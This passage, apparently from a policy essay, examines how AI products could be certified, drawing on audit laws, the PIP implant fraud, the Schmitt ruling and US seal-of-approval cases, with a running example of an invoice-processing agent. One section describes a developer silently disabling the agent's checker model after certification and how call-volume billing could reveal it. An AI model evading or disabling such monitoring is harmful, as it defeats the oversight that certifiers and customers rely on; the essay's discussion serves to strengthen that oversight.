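| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary | The state registers auditors and designates IVOs | The auditor can lose its registration or designation |
| California, November recommendations | Mandatory for major frontier developers | The state would license IVOs | Loss of license for the IVO; a shutdown order if a model poses an imminent catastrophic threat |
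| Illinois, SB 315 | Mandatory every year for large frontier developers | The developer hires an auditor, who must follow generally accepted auditing standards | The auditor reports violations; the attorney general can see the report, and the public gets a summary |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Mandatory twice a year for large frontier developers | A federal center would license IVOs | The center can refer the case to the attorney general or discipline the IVO |
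| White House accord | Voluntary | The company chooses | No legal penalty |
| UK roadmap | Voluntary | Possibly a professional body, later | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act, Annex VII | Mandatory for some biometric systems | Member states designate notified bodies | The provider cannot legally sell the system in the EU |

Illinois has required audits before organizing the auditing profession, while California is organizing the profession first and may require audits later. The Illinois audits must follow "generally accepted" standards, although trade associations opposing AB 1405 had complained that AI auditing had no comprehensive standards and was "virtually non-existent". Requiring audits first gives auditors the paying customers they need to hire and train people, but the early audits may be poor. Organizing the profession first avoids weak mandatory audits, but few firms may bother to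 qualify as auditors while audits are optional.

### The PIP breast implants

None of these laws sets out what a certifier owes people harmed by a product it approved. The best-known case concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. European law required a notified body to approve the implants, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system and examined the design documents, which specified an approved medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP secretly filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel.

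Between November 1998 and November 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times and announced every visit in advance. Employees hid the unapproved gel before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after doctors had reported an unusual number of ruptures. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP's implants.

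PIP went bankrupt, so patients looked for someone else who could pay. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the company would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body.

In February 2017, in *Schmitt* (C-219/15), the court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfill its obligations. The court also held that the certifier's work was meant to protect patients, but that each country's law determines when a careless certifier must compensate them.

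National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017 because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had overlooked a warning sign. In 2020, in another PIP case, the same court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients and sent the case back to a lower court.

In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021, an appeals court in Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and had to compensate many of the women who had sued. The certifier's work was the same for German and French patients. A company that certifies AI products across Europe could likewise face different outcomes in different countries for a single mistake.

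### What the PIP case means for an AI certifier

The problem with the implants was that PIP got one design approved and then made something else. A developer can do the same after certification by switching to a cheaper model or turning off a monitor. A review of the architecture, however good, would not reveal this.

Business records might expose this kind of fraud. Comparing the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it sold would probably have exposed its fraud. The certifier of the invoice agent can make a similar comparison. If customers process 100,000 invoices a month and the checker has to read each one, the company should be paying its AI laboratory for at least 100,000 calls to the checker model. A bill for 20,000 would suggest that the company had turned off the checker for most invoices.

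The EU has since required notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples of their products. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits and lets the notified body run additional tests, but does not require unannounced visits. An AI certifier can cheaply go beyond these requirements by sending test prompts from ordinary customer accounts.

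Under the *Schmitt* ruling, a certifier's duties grow once it has evidence of a problem. A certifier that receives a nightly report on the invoice agent will see many more warning signs than one that visits once a year, and a court could ask why it ignored one of them. A certifier worried about lawsuits may therefore prefer to monitor less. To prevent this, the certification scheme should set a minimum amount of monitoring.

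### Seals of approval in American courts

American courts have also considered whether a buyer can sue the organization behind a seal. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman bought shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a Hearst magazine. She slipped in them on a vinyl floor and was injured. She claimed that the shoes were dangerously slippery and that Hearst had tested them carelessly or not at all.

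A California appeals court let her sue Hearst for negligent misrepresentation. It held that Hearst had a duty to take ordinary care in awarding the seal, because it had lent its reputation to the shoes for its own profit and encouraged the public to rely on the seal. The court did not hold Hearst to the stricter standard for manufacturers, who can be liable for a defective product even if they were careful. It left the question of whether Hearst had been careless for a trial.

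In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a federal court in Delaware allowed a similar claim to proceed against Underwriters Laboratories, which certified designs. A fire extinguisher had exploded and injured a man, who argued that the laboratory had been negligent in approving the extinguisher's design.

The people in these cases suffered physical injuries. Someone who buys an invoice agent is more likely to lose money, and courts are usually more cautious about making careless professionals pay for financial losses. In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1992), California's supreme court held that investors and others who were not a financial auditor's clients generally could not sue the auditor for negligence just because they had relied on its report. They could sue for negligent misrepresentation if the auditor had intended to influence them in a particular transaction or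 a similar one.

Under that rule, a court could decide for or against an AI certifier. The certifier might argue that, like a financial auditor, it worked for the developer and did not know who would read its statement. But a certificate on a product's website is meant to persuade buyers, much like the seal on the shoes. It will be harder for a certifier to claim that it owed buyers nothing the more it encourages them to rely on its mark.

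Precise claims in the certificate reduce this risk for the certifier and also protect the buyer, provided they are true. Almost any loss would seem to contradict a certificate that called the agent "safe". If the certificate instead said that two specialists spent 80 hours trying to cause a wrong payment and did not succeed, a customer would have to show that the specialists had worked fewer hours, had succeeded, or had been careless.

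### How much a certifier could pay

Customers who win in court may still recover little, because a certifier can pay only what it has and what its insurance covers. Suppose the certifier misses an obvious flaw in the invoice agent, and a thief uses the flaw to take $50,000 from each of 500 customers, $25 million in total. A certifier with $2 million of its own money and $5 million of insurance could repay at most 28 percent of the loss.

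The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry appropriate liability insurance, unless the member state accepts the liability or does the assessment itself. California could make insurance a condition for designating IVOs, though SB 813 does not list it among the criteria the agency must consider. An insurer would also have reason to check how carefully the certifier works, which would add another layer of supervision.

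Lawmakers could go further and make certifiers pay whenever a certified product fails, even if the certifier did nothing wrong. With a 1 percent chance of the $25 million loss, the certifier would pay $250,000 on average, more than the $240,000 it charges for the review. It would have to roughly double its price or stop certifying such products. If it had to pay only for its own carelessness, and carelessness accounted for one such loss in ten, the average would fall to $25,000, which is enough to encourage careful work without making reviews unaffordable.

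No certifier or insurer could pay for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, so the threat of criminal charges for lying in a report would probably have more effect than the threat of a lawsuit.

### Using a certificate as a defense

How much a certificate protects a developer from liability depends on the legal system. In American law, the strongest protection comes from government approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a medical device that passed the Food and Drug Administration's most rigorous review. No private AI certificate offers comparable protection. California's SB 813 makes an audit relevant evidence, which is roughly how American courts already treat compliance with industry standards.

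Suppose a thief steals from one of the invoice company's customers in August, the customer sues, and the company produces its certificate. The customer's lawyers would first check the certificate's scope, because it does not apply if the thief used an invoice without a purchase order. They would then check the public register. If the claim about resistance to attacks lapsed when the company replaced the agent's model in May, the company had been on notice for three months that nobody had tested the new model against them.

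Even a valid certificate can hurt the company that holds it. The invoice agent's certificate states that a dishonest employee could direct up to $2,000 a week to one supplier without a second person's approval. If that happens, the company cannot claim it didn't know of the risk. It can argue that it told its customers, who could have added their own check, but this defense works only if they received the full certificate and not just the seal.

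Some developers will respond by asking certifiers to leave such risks out. A certifier should refuse, if only to protect itself. A buyer harmed by a risk that the certifier found and concealed would have a much stronger case against it than Schmitt had against TÜV Rheinland.
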